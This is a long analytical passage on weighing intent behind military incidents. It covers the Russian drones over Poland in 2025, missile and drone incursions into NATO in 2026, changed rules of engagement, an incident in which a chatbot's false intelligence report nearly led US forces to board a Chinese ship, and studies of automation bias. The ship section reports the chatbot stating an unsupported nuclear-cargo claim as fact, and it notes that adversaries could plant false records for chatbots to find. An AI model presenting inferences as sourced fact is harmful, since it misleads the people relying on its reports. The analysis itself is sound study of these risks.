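Those who believe Russia sent the drones on purpose point first to how many there were. Single drones had strayed into Poland before, but never so many in one night. *2025 Russian drone incursion into Poland*, an encyclopedia article, quotes the analysts Justin Bronk and Justin Crump, who thought the scale made a deliberate act almost certain. The argument is strong if drones go astray independently. Jamming weakens it, because one jammer can mislead a whole group, so twenty lost drones may have a single cause. The 19 incursions also amount to less than 5% of the drones Russia launched that night.

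The routes are better evidence. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia programmed drones along previously used violation routes*, InformNapalm, a Ukrainian volunteer group, concluded that Russia had set a course through Polish territory. The group also reported that some of the drones carried Polish and Lithuanian SIM cards, which would let them use mobile networks in those countries. Foreign SIM cards can also roam in Ukraine, so they show preparation but not where the drones were meant to fly. InformNapalm also supports Ukraine, which wanted its allies to treat the incursion as an attack. A full flight log from a recovered drone would resolve much of this uncertainty.

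The evidence about fuel supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Demagog's *Foreign drones over Poland. Where did they come from and why?*, a Polish fact-check, reports that the recovered drones carried no warheads or surveillance equipment, which made them lighter, and that experts suspected additional fuel tanks. Extra fuel would suit either a probe of Poland or a decoy that had to fly around Ukraine for hours. Russia's claim about range weakens its own case, because if these drones normally fly at most 700 km, the ones that came down deep inside Poland probably had extra fuel or took off closer to the border.

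The lack of warheads is consistent with either a deliberate test of NATO or an accident. A planner who wanted to watch NATO's reaction without killing anyone would send unarmed drones, but Russia also uses unarmed decoys against Ukraine to exhaust its air defences. Prosecutors in Lublin described the recovered machines as decoys. Two months later Lieutenant General Maciej Klisz revised the assessment, saying that some of the drones had carried explosives, 23 had crossed the border, and some had flown 300 km into the country (Euromaidan Press' *Poland revises drone threat assessment* (2025)). The explosives made the incursion more dangerous than the first reports suggested, but they are weaker evidence of its purpose, because armed drones are what one would expect to stray from an attack on Ukraine.

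Belarus's messages are the best evidence that the drones had lost navigation. Sharing tracking data with Poland made the drones easier to shoot down, so Belarus is unlikely to have done it to help a secret Russian operation. But Russia may have planned the incursion without telling Belarus.

A third possibility fits the evidence at least as well as the other two. Russian planners may have routed decoys along the Polish border, knowing that some would cross and not minding if they did. They would have learned how NATO reacted without ordering an attack on Poland, and the ministry's statement about targets would be true, since a decoy has no target to destroy. Hanna Shelest, a Ukrainian analyst quoted by Michigan Public (2025), described a "deliberate policy of checking air defense". The public evidence makes an innocent navigation failure the least likely of the three explanations, whether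 Russia ordered the crossings or merely accepted them.

### What the owner's words were worth

| | Pakistan, 2022 | Poland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | One supersonic missile | 19 to 23 slow drones |
| Warhead | None | None according to the first findings, explosives in some according to later ones |
| Relations | Hostile nuclear powers in a quiet period | Russia at war next door, with Poland supporting its enemy |
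| Time available | Under seven minutes | Most of a night |
| Explanation | An admission after two days, later revised | A partial denial the same afternoon |
| Channels | Hotlines that India did not use | Belarusian messages overnight, a Russian offer to consult afterwards |

Russia made a statement sooner than India did, but it was less informative than India's, because Russia could have issued the same statement if it had sent the drones on purpose. India's government went against its own interest by admitting that its forces had lost control of a missile and then blaming its own officers.

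A message sent while the machine is still flying would be more convincing than either. If India had telephoned at 18:45 to say that it had launched a missile by mistake, described its course and invited Pakistan to shoot it down, it would have given up whatever advantage an attacker hopes for. Such a call also helps the other side choose between taking cover and firing. But it would have had to come within minutes, and an officer who has just made such a mistake may be reluctant to call the enemy first.

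An owner's silence is weaker evidence of intent than it feels. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of owners whose machine has strayed stay silent for the first day, out of embarrassment or confusion, and that 90% of those who sent it on purpose do the same. A day of silence then raises a 10% suspicion of intent to about 14%. If a government never explains itself, the two rates are nearly equal and the neighbour learns almost nothing from its silence. In 2025 Dmitry Peskov, President Putin's spokesman, refused to comment and complained that Poland had not contacted Moscow.

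### Drones and missiles over NATO in 2026

Drones from the war in Ukraine kept entering NATO countries, and some of them were Ukrainian. Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* (2026) counts more than 40 incursions into Romania in the first half of the year. Farther north, Russian jamming and false navigation signals increasingly diverted Ukrainian attack drones into the Baltic states and Finland. The North Atlantic Council, where the allies' ambassadors meet, discussed the violations in Poland and Romania on 12 August and declared its solidarity with both countries (NATO (2026)).

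| Date in 2026 | Intrusion | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Drone over Estonia, probably Ukrainian | A Romanian F-16 shot it down |
| 29 May | Russian drone hit a residential building in Galați, Romania, and injured two people | Romania hardened its policy and shot down its first drone on 24 July |
| 30 July | Russian Kh-101 cruise missile exploded in an empty field at Tarnawa-Kolonia, Poland | Polish forces were ready to fire, Tusk said, but did not |
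| 11 November | Drone of unknown type flew from Belarus into Lithuania | Jets held fire near the city of Kaunas, then failed twice to bring it down |
| 20 November | Three Kh-101 missiles fell in Poland | Allied jets took off but did not fire |
| 27 November | Drone of unknown origin briefly entered Latvia | An interceptor drone returned without identifying it |

The order to fire in Estonia came before anyone had established whose drone it was. Defence Minister Hanno Pevkur said that the authorities had decided to bring it down "given the trajectory" and that it had most probably been meant for Russian targets (Associated Press' *Romanian jet shoots down what’s believed to have been a Ukrainian drone* (2026)). Like the aircraft that Patriot crews shot down in 2003, the drone was friendly, but it had nobody aboard. A Ukrainian spokesman promptly apologised, according to TheBlaze's *Ukrainian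 military drone shot down over NATO country, prompting apologies* (2026). The Estonians believed Ukraine largely because it had no reason to attack them. Few would have believed the same apology from Russia.

The Lithuanian case in November shows the risks of firing. Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026) reports that the pilots first had to let the drone pass because it was over a city. They later fired a missile that missed, and its fragments came down in a rural district. A Lithuanian officer thought the drone might have lost its way during a Ukrainian attack on Russia. Even a hit is expensive, since Kyiv Independent puts an air-to-air missile at $400,000 and the drone at $35,000.

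The three missiles that struck Poland on 20 November, during one of the largest Russian attacks of the war, revived the dispute of 2025, this time over heavier weapons. Officials first reported two missiles and a jet-powered drone. Two days later, prosecutors identified all three objects as Kh-101 missiles that a factory near Moscow had built within the previous two months (Defence24's *Not drones. Three Kh-101 missiles struck Poland*).

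The case for intent rests on timing. European troops were rehearsing a deployment to Ukraine at Nowa Dęba, in southeastern Poland, and several defence ministers were there or on their way when one missile fell about 35 km from the site. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that Russia timed the violation to test NATO and discourage support for Ukraine (Antena 3's *ISW*, 2026). Tusk said that it "does not look like an accident" (Fakti.bg's *Donald Tusk*). Hours before these missiles fell, Trump said that Putin had been landing "a couple of little missiles, by mistake" (Freedom Bunker's *Trump Shrugs Off Putin ‘Landing A Couple Of Little Missiles’ In Poland*, 2026), so his remark is not evidence against intent in this case.

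Poland's operational commander estimated that Russia had fired 72 Kh-101s that night (Vivdych, 2026, *Russian missiles that fell in Poland were only weeks old*). If one such missile in 100 strays into Poland by accident, the chance of three or more doing so in a raid of that size is about 4%. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is roughly 1 in 18,000. Nobody outside Russia knows the rate. Both estimates also assume that missiles stray independently, but a jammer or a mistake in a shared flight plan could divert several together. The wreckage established the type and origin of the missiles but not whether anyone had aimed them at Poland, as IBTimes UK's *Russia Sends Three Kh-101 Cruise Missiles Into Polish Airspace* (2026) notes. Russian officials had not commented by 22 November (DeCamp, 2026, *Polish Prosecutors Say Three Russian Kh-101 Cruise Missiles Fell in Poland*).

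On 23 November a Russian drone with surveillance equipment entered Poland, flew a circle over Lublin province and left towards Ukraine. The equipment and the return trip make the flight look more deliberate than a crash in a field would. The circle alone is weak evidence of intent, because drones are also commonly programmed to circle when they lose their control link.

### Must anyone settle the question of intent?

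NATO's leaders have often tried to avoid the question of intent. Two days after the 2025 incursion, Secretary General Mark Rutte called it "reckless" and "unacceptable" whatever Russia had intended, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. After the missiles of November 2026, the alliance's spokesperson said that "Russia bears full responsibility" but made no finding on intent, in a statement reproduced in enikos.gr's *Στο πλευρό της Πολωνίας το NATO* (2026). Both statements rest on the argument that a state is responsible for its machines, so the victim need not prove why one crossed the border.

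There are good reasons to hold the owner strictly responsible, whatever the machine's purpose. The owner holds the evidence of intent, and a rule that requires proof of intent rewards the owner for withholding it. Under strict responsibility, a malfunction is no excuse, so the owner has a reason to test its machines, route them away from borders and equip them to be destroyed in flight, which the BrahMos apparently was not. Allies who disagree about Russian motives can also issue a joint statement the same week. International law broadly supports strict responsibility, because a state is generally responsible for what its armed forces do, and a violation of airspace does not require a hostile motive.

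But a state can be responsible for an accident without being a legitimate target for retaliation. India owed Pakistan an apology and compensation for the damage. If Pakistan had fired a missile back because "a state answers for its machines", it would have punished an accident and perhaps started a war. The rule can also discourage honesty, because a state that faces the same penalty whether it admits the accident or keeps quiet has little reason to use the hotline.

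A single penalty for accidents and attacks is hard to set. One mild enough to be fair to India might not deter a state that wants to probe its neighbour's defences, and one severe enough to deter the probe would be unjust to a state whose machine really did fail. Governments can partly avoid this problem by judging the owner's precautions instead of its motives. Pevkur did so when he told Ukraine that its drones' routes had to stay as far from NATO territory as possible. Under that standard, a first stray drone calls for an apology, and a twentieth along the same route calls for a stronger response, even if nobody can prove that the owner wanted any of them to cross.

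Strict responsibility also assumes that people know whose machine it was. In November 2022 a missile killed two farm workers in the Polish village of Przewodów. Ukrainian officials and several news organisations at first blamed Russia, but the missile was a Ukrainian air defence weapon. And when Russian jamming pushes a Ukrainian drone into Estonia, Ukraine owns the drone but Russia is to blame for the diversion. Ukraine can be held responsible for choosing the route, but holding it responsible for the jamming too would reward Russia for interfering.

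A commander can decide whether to intercept, warn the public or close an airport without knowing whether the crossing was deliberate, since those measures protect people either way. Governments soon have to judge intent, because how they reply depends partly on whether they expect the machine's owner to do it again.

### New rules for opening fire

Poland changed its procedures twice in September 2026. On 17 September, its operational commander authorised F-16 pilots in advance to shoot down a fast object if it crossed the border. The object hit the ground 4 km short of the border (Großwald's *Poland's Operational Commander Issues a Pre-Authorised Shoot-Down Order for a Jet Drone* (2026)). Advance authorisation saves the minutes a pilot would spend asking for permission, and because this order applied only if the object crossed the border, it never took effect.

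Eleven days later the deputy defence minister, Cezary Tomczyk, announced a broader change. In peacetime, pilots had previously needed to fly close enough to see a target. Under the new procedure they could rely on "positive identification", which uses radar and other data on speed, altitude and course, together with the lack of an IFF reply. Tomczyk said the change was needed because fast jet drones and cruise missiles leave very little time, but that identification would still require a "sufficiently high degree of certainty" because civilian aircraft share the sky (Notes from Poland's *Poland changes rules of engagement for firing on foreign aircraft* (2026)). He said such powers are normally reserved for war or martial law (Kyiv Independent's *Poland to ease rules for shooting down drones, missiles entering from Russia*). Pakistan kept the same distinction between peace and war in 2022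 and let the BrahMos pass.

A flight profile and an unanswered challenge also led a Patriot crew to shoot down the Tornado in 2003. The Polish procedure has some protection that the Patriot crew lacked, because it adds Ukrainian tracking data and no-fly zones, where few innocent aircraft should be. According to Großwald's *Signal No. 155 · Poland to allow shoot-downs without seeing the target* (2026), the announcement did not specify whether the rule covered crewed aircraft, or whether it applied through NATO's chain of command or only Poland's. The uncertainty about crewed aircraft could be serious, because they stray too. On 23 September, a Russian military helicopter had flown about 300 metres into Poland for 42 seconds.

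The second gap may have mattered in November. General Ireneusz Nowak, the operational commander, said Polish and allied forces had not fired at the three missiles because the situation did not meet the conditions in Poland's rules of engagement. h.ua's *Польща запропонувала зміни для збиття російських ракет і дронів* (2026) reports that Swedish pilots could not identify the missiles in bad weather. If they still needed to see their targets, the September change did not cover them. The Institute for the Study of War offers another explanation, that Poland probably expected that shooting the missiles down would endanger more people than letting them fall in open country. The head of Poland's National Security Bureau, Bartosz Grodecki, then called for fewer legal limits and for letting pilots fire without visual confirmation in doubtful cases.

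Poland also asked its allies to consider shooting down Russian missiles over Ukraine if they were heading for NATO territory. Stan (2026) reports in *„Fără consens”. Rutte recunoaște eșecul țărilor NATO în privința solicitării majore* that foreign ministers discussed this on 2 December without reaching agreement. PRO TV Chișinău's *NATO, tot mai divizată în privința răspunsului la provocările Rusiei*, drawing on Politico, adds that US secretary of state Marco Rubio saw nothing controversial in the idea if Poland carried it out together with Ukraine, while Germany feared a direct confrontation with Russia.

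Earlier interception would give pilots more time and keep debris out of Poland, but they would have to fire before knowing which missiles would cross. On 20 November the Polish military tracked up to 11 missiles and drones that might have entered the country, and three did. Shooting at all 11 over Ukraine could have meant firing at eight that were never going to reach Poland. Ukraine would have welcomed every shot, but Russia could have regarded each one as NATO joining the war.

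## The AI-written report that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American officers received a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had based the report on an answer from an AI chatbot. It looked like any other piece of intelligence, unlike the unexpected objects on radar that alerted Pakistani and Polish officers to a problem. Aircraft were already in the air and a boarding party was preparing when officials discovered the mistake.

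Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* cites all four for the plan to intercept the ship, but only two for the boarding party and two for the aircraft. One person called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Other outlets relied on CNN's account, so they do not independently confirm it.

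### How the error travelled

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list, which came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii. According to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put this conclusion into the usual format for intelligence reports, and the document circulated within the military.

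| Stage | What happened | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The analyst asked about the manifest | Reading the manifest, or calling the headquarters in Hawaii |
| Answer | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | Tracing the nuclear claim to a passage in a source |
| Report | AI put the finding into the standard format | A second analyst's review, or a note that a chatbot had identified the cargo |
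| Circulation | Officials accepted the report and planned an interception | Advice from weapons specialists, or a source the chatbot had not used |
| Preparation | Aircraft took off and a boarding party got ready | A closer look at the underlying intelligence, which stopped the operation |

It is unclear whether anyone tried the earlier checks.

CNN's sources called the error a hallucination, the usual word for a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The word covers different kinds of error. If the chatbot invented a cargo that none of its sources mentioned, an analyst checking those sources would have found nothing to support it. But if the manifest listed real equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, such as vacuum pumps, the analyst would have found a line that seemed to support the claim and could have misread it too.

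The chatbot's mistake was probably a specification error. Engineers train language models to produce plausible text, and the chatbot did so when the task required verified facts. An opponent could deliberately cause the same error by planting false shipping records where a chatbot will find them, though nothing suggests that anyone did so here.

The mix of sources may have made the claim look stronger than it was. A reader told that public records and intercepts both support a claim will reasonably think that two independent sources agree. But if neither mentioned nuclear components and the chatbot supplied the connection, the chatbot was the claim's only source.

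The claim was also unlikely to begin with. Suppose, with invented figures, that one manifest in 10,000 conceals parts for a nuclear weapon, and that a chatbot wrongly reports such parts in one innocent manifest in 1,000. Even if the chatbot never misses a real case, about ten out of every eleven such reports will be false. An office that used the same chatbot to summarise meetings would hardly notice an error in one summary out of 1,000.

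### Why nothing looked wrong

Operators can tell when a drone has left its course because they know where it should be. But an intelligence report is meant to tell readers something new, so nobody knows in advance what it should contain, and a surprising claim is no sign of a fault. In this case, there was apparently no error message or dead link to prompt a question either.

A chatbot's errors are more like the realistic exercise data that NORAD's officers saw in November 1979 than the random numbers from the failed chip in June 1980. But the officers in 1979 could check a direct feed from the sensors, while someone reading the report about the ship had to ask for the underlying intelligence.

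According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, military decision-makers are used to treating documents in the standard format as reliable. They had better reason to when analysts wrote these reports by hand. An analyst had to go through the sources and decide what each one supported, so a finished report was some evidence that a trained person had done that work. Software can now produce a report in the same format without anyone doing that work.

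The report also matched what its readers feared. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* notes that the United States had vowed not to let Iran have nuclear weapons, which gave officers a reason to look for this kind of shipment. The wording of the analyst's question is not public, but if the analyst was looking for such a shipment too, the question may have biased the answer, because chatbot answers often follow suggestions in the question.

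Pressure on analysts to produce reports faster may have made automation bias more likely. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that intelligence officials told CNN this pressure came from the spread of AI, which the Pentagon's strategy encourages. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* adds that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny.

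The analyst chose to circulate the report, and officials chose to act on it. As far as anyone has reported, the chatbot controlled no ship or aircraft. But human approval did little good as long as the people approving each step did not look at the evidence behind it.

### Marking where an assessment came from

Readers might have questioned the report sooner if it had shown which statements came from a source and which from a chatbot. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets a similar requirement for analysts in the US intelligence agencies, who must describe the quality of their sources and separate the underlying information from their own judgements. A chatbot's inference fits neither category well, because no source reported it and no analyst reasoned it out. It is unclear whether the report on the ship met this standard, or even fell under it.

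A general label such as "produced with AI" would not help much. Once analysts format most of their reports with AI, nearly every report will carry the label and readers will ignore it. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that the Pentagon promotes its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, for both research and document formatting. Formatting should leave a report's claims unchanged, but research adds new ones, so the two uses need different warnings.

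A mark on a single claim would be more useful. The one on the claim about the ship's cargo might have read: "A language model identified this cargo. No source mentions nuclear components. Nobody has checked the manifest." An officer who read that would probably have phoned to check before sending aircraft.

Marks of this kind would also protect against circular reporting, in which a claim comes back to its author and seems to confirm itself. If a second analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship after the false report entered the government's files, the chatbot could have found the report and cited it as evidence.

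However, analysts in a hurry will skip the marks unless the software adds them automatically, and some readers may dismiss sound findings just because AI contributed to them. An officer without clearance to read an intercept also has to trust whoever wrote the mark.

### What is still unknown

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists several companies with Pentagon AI deals, including SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Amazon. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the distinction may matter little for accuracy. It matters more for secrecy, because feeding classified material into a public chatbot would also have been a security breach. Most accounts describe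 the chatbot as drawing on classified files, which suggests a government system, but The Indian Express writes that the analyst fed the classified material into it.

The published accounts do not say who ordered the closer look or why. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify where the ship was going, so outsiders cannot tell how soon it would have reached port. Officials took the closer look shortly before the planned operation, which could mean minutes or hours. Aircraft were in the air, but that does not narrow the timing, because a patrol plane can follow a ship long before anyone boards it.

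Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN. Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026) reports that, hours after the story appeared, a Defense Department official told the news agency Europa Press that the department was committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence, but declined to discuss specific reports or alleged plans. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* has a nearly identical statement. The department neither confirmed nor denied the story. It cited a policy of not commenting on such matters, so its refusal is weak evidence either way. The same day, President Trump barred CNN and two other news organisations from the White House over what he called fake news, but did not say whether this story was a reason.

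### Did it almost start a war?

American forces prepared to board the ship but did not do so, and it continued its voyage. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but calls what actually happened "merely a misuse of resources". War would have followed only if the boarding had gone ahead, China had responded with force, and both governments had then failed to contain the fighting.

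SAN's *Trump says ship seized by US had ‘gift from China’ for Iran* describes another American seizure during the war. Trump claimed that the Navy blew a hole in the ship's engine room after the crew resisted. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that China rejected "any false association and speculation". In 1993, the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors in a Saudi port found none, and China demanded an apology, but no fighting followed.

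Boarding a Chinese-flagged ship would have been a greater affront than seizing Chinese cargo, and the death of a Chinese sailor would have made restraint harder. Even so, war was unlikely. A one-in-100 chance of fighting between two nuclear powers would be far too much to risk on a false report, but most people would not say that a war with those odds almost happened.

China's later reaction is weak evidence of how it would have responded to a boarding. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quotes Chinese analysts who used the episode to argue for cooperation on AI safety. Feng writes for the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, and the analysts could more easily stay calm because the boarding never took place.

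### Did the human check work?

The safeguards arguably worked, since officials found the error before anyone boarded the ship. Militaries tend to examine evidence more closely as an action becomes more serious, so a false report can pass earlier checks and still be caught at the last review. If such a review is compulsory before a boarding, the safeguard worked as planned. But the review came oddly late, because a cargo ship travels at perhaps 30 kilometres an hour and aircraft can keep it in view. Unless the ship was close to port, officers had time to read the underlying intelligence before they readied a boarding party.

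It's also possible that someone happened to ask. US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools and that no single standard exists for verifying their output. One source said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Those are only the cases somebody noticed, and a false report that doesn't lead to a dramatic operation may never be read again. Even without a common standard, this command may have had its own procedure. But catching one error is weak evidence that a review is reliable, because a review that misses half of all such errors would have had an even chance of catching this one.

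Critics of the tool argue, with good reason, that a chatbot is a poor judge of what a ship is carrying because it can answer fluently whether or not it has evidence. That is a strong objection to letting it make the final identification, but a weaker one to using AI at all. A model could usefully search thousands of manifests for entries that deserve attention, provided a person then reads them. Banning chatbots would not end false reports about cargo either, since American intelligence was wrong about the *Yinhe* without one. The Maritime Executive points out that newer models make up less information. That should help, though readers may become less watchful as errors become rarer.

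The record of the review would be the best evidence of whether the check was part of the procedure or happened by luck. It would have been part of the procedure if a standing order required staff to consult the sources before any boarding. A message from one uneasy officer would suggest that the outcome depended on who was on duty. To judge the chatbot, investigators would need its log and the manifest. They could then give the same material to analysts working without AI and see how many made the same mistake.

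An exercise would show more about how staff would handle the next false report than this single episode can. Its organisers could plant false reports, some written by AI and some by people, and record how far each one got before the staff stopped it. They would need many reports, because a staff that caught 20 out of 20 might still miss as many as 14% of such reports. If the staff caught the human-written reports much earlier, that would suggest AI was making errors harder to see. If both kinds got equally far, the weakness would be in the review process, and replacing the chatbot would not fix it.

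## What experiments show about how people judge machines

Experimenters can give hundreds of people the same problem and change a single detail, such as whether advice comes from a person or an algorithm. Nobody can rerun the 2026 incident, in which the analyst passed on a chatbot's false answer, to see whether a more sceptical reader or a clearer label on the report would have made a difference. Some experiments test how far people believe their own side's systems, and others test how governments might react when a machine is damaged or causes harm. All are less realistic than real operations because the participants know that nobody will die.

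### Do people follow a machine's advice too readily?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In a simpler version of a Patriot crew's task, participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten real rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each.

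In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep or change their own. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The researchers randomized these details and whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, based on their knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the adviser was an algorithm, people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching. The chance rose to 25% partway up the scale and fell to 16% at the top. The researchers see this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

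The curve is better evidence of who relies on a machine than of who relies on it too much, because switching from a wrong answer to a right one is a good use of advice. Participants also averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, about what guessing would give (2.5), and people who can barely do a task have good reason to defer to an adviser that has passed extensive tests. The participants seem to have understood this, since those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on an algorithm's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

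In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. To measure errors, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check an algorithm's advice against a guide to the aircraft.

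| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds in which the participant followed wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rounds that the researchers counted as rejecting correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second and fourth rows are shares of all the rounds analysed. The third covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups, including practice scores. The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested their adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

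Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training caused the difference, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They also took it three years after the public did, when people had far more experience with AI. The cadets followed wrong advice in only 20 rounds, so a few different answers would have changed their error rate noticeably.

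The figure in the bottom row of the table is probably much too high, which makes it weaker evidence than it appears of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an algorithm as adviser in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included an algorithm's advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard that the algorithm agreed and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

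If half the advice was correct and the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, then only about 30 of the 229 recorded rejections were real. If their first answers were right 85% of the time, about 10 were. Cadets would still have refused good advice in a quarter to a half of the cases where it could have helped them, and accepted bad advice in about a tenth of the cases where it could have hurt them. Aversion may well have been the more common failing, but by a much smaller margin than 44% to 4%.

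Better evidence of distrust comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which reports two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), one of the researchers behind what appears to be the same study argues that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence.

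This result is hard to reconcile with reports from the war in Gaza that Israeli operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve targets suggested by Lavender, an AI system. A reader commenting on Schneier's article suspected that the participants were more careful because they knew researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, the experiment may be consistent with how Lavender was used, because officers can distrust a system while their organisation's rules require them to act on its output. An experiment on individuals would not show the effect of those rules.

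Less aversion to machines is not always an improvement, because an explanation does harm when it makes a wrong recommendation more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Researchers testing explanations therefore have to check whether participants accept more of the right recommendations without also accepting more of the wrong ones.

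### What raises or lowers officers' trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed a more senior group, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the US military draws its future generals and admirals. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports nearly 100 usable responses and describes the group as a convenience sample, meaning people he could reach rather than a cross-section of the military.

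Each officer read nine scenarios about a war in which American forces used a new AI technology against a comparable enemy. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the system's precision, how much control people kept, who regulated it and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) found that civilian deaths affected trust most. The highest toll, 1,000 to 2,000 deaths, reduced trust by 0.31 compared with a toll of at most two. Trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those in which people and machines shared control. It rose from 0.59 at the lowest level of precision to 0.70 at the highest. International regulation added about 0.09 compared with no regulation, and American regulation added almost as much. Trust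 did not clearly depend on whether the system operated on land, in the air or in space, or on whether China and Russia had adopted it too.

Lushenko concludes that officers are sceptical of AI, but the average scores suggest a milder attitude, since even fully autonomous systems scored above neutral. Only the scenarios with the most civilian deaths scored below neutral, at 0.47. Trust was also lower when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. One officer wrote that for strike systems with no person to hold accountable, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy".

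In the scenarios, the officers learned how many civilians the system had killed and how many soldiers it had saved before they rated it, so they were partly judging the outcome, which a commander in the middle of an anomaly doesn't know. The results on precision, human control and regulation are more useful for predicting how much an officer will trust a system at the start, because he can know these in advance. Lushenko also applies the findings to advice on strategy, although the scenarios were about technology in use on the battlefield. He argues that officers probably judge both in similar ways, but this survey did not test that.

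In separate work, Lushenko found that officers can support adopting a system without trusting it. One officer in the 2023 survey said they would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that it was a big part of the future. A survey that asks only about support may therefore not show how a crew will behave when the machine does something odd. Officers may still override a system they favoured buying, or obey orders to follow one they opposed.

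An officer's responsibilities also affect trust. Lushenko describes a study by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, which found that soldiers who coordinate air strikes with ground forces preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. Like the Israeli result on collateral damage, this suggests that people want a human involved when mistakes would do more harm, even if they accept the machine for routine work.

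The effect of age is less clear. In the Chinese ship case, several of CNN's sources thought that younger analysts trusted AI too easily. Lushenko found some support for this in November 2023, when he gave his survey to nearly 500 officer cadets at universities across the United States. They trusted the technology more than the war college officers did and tolerated lower accuracy if the technology contributed more to the mission. But the West Point cadets were more cautious than civilians of their own age. Civilians who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets, more disagreed than agreed, by 7 points.

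### Do governments retaliate less for a lost drone?

In a confrontation, a government has to decide not only whether to trust its own equipment but also how to respond to an incident involving a machine. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave national security professionals a crisis in which an opponent shot down an American military aircraft. He randomly assigned groups to be told either that the aircraft was a drone or that it had a crew, and kept everything else the same. His games are more informative than most because an ordinary wargame has no comparison group.

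The players' decisions supported what Lin-Greenberg calls "remote-controlled restraint", the idea that governments escalate less over a drone than over a crewed aircraft. He also checked the finding with a survey experiment. The idea also fits a real case from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone, at a time of high tension between the two countries. President Trump approved a strike but called it off, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The World (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. That is plausible, but one case cannot rule out other reasons for restraint.

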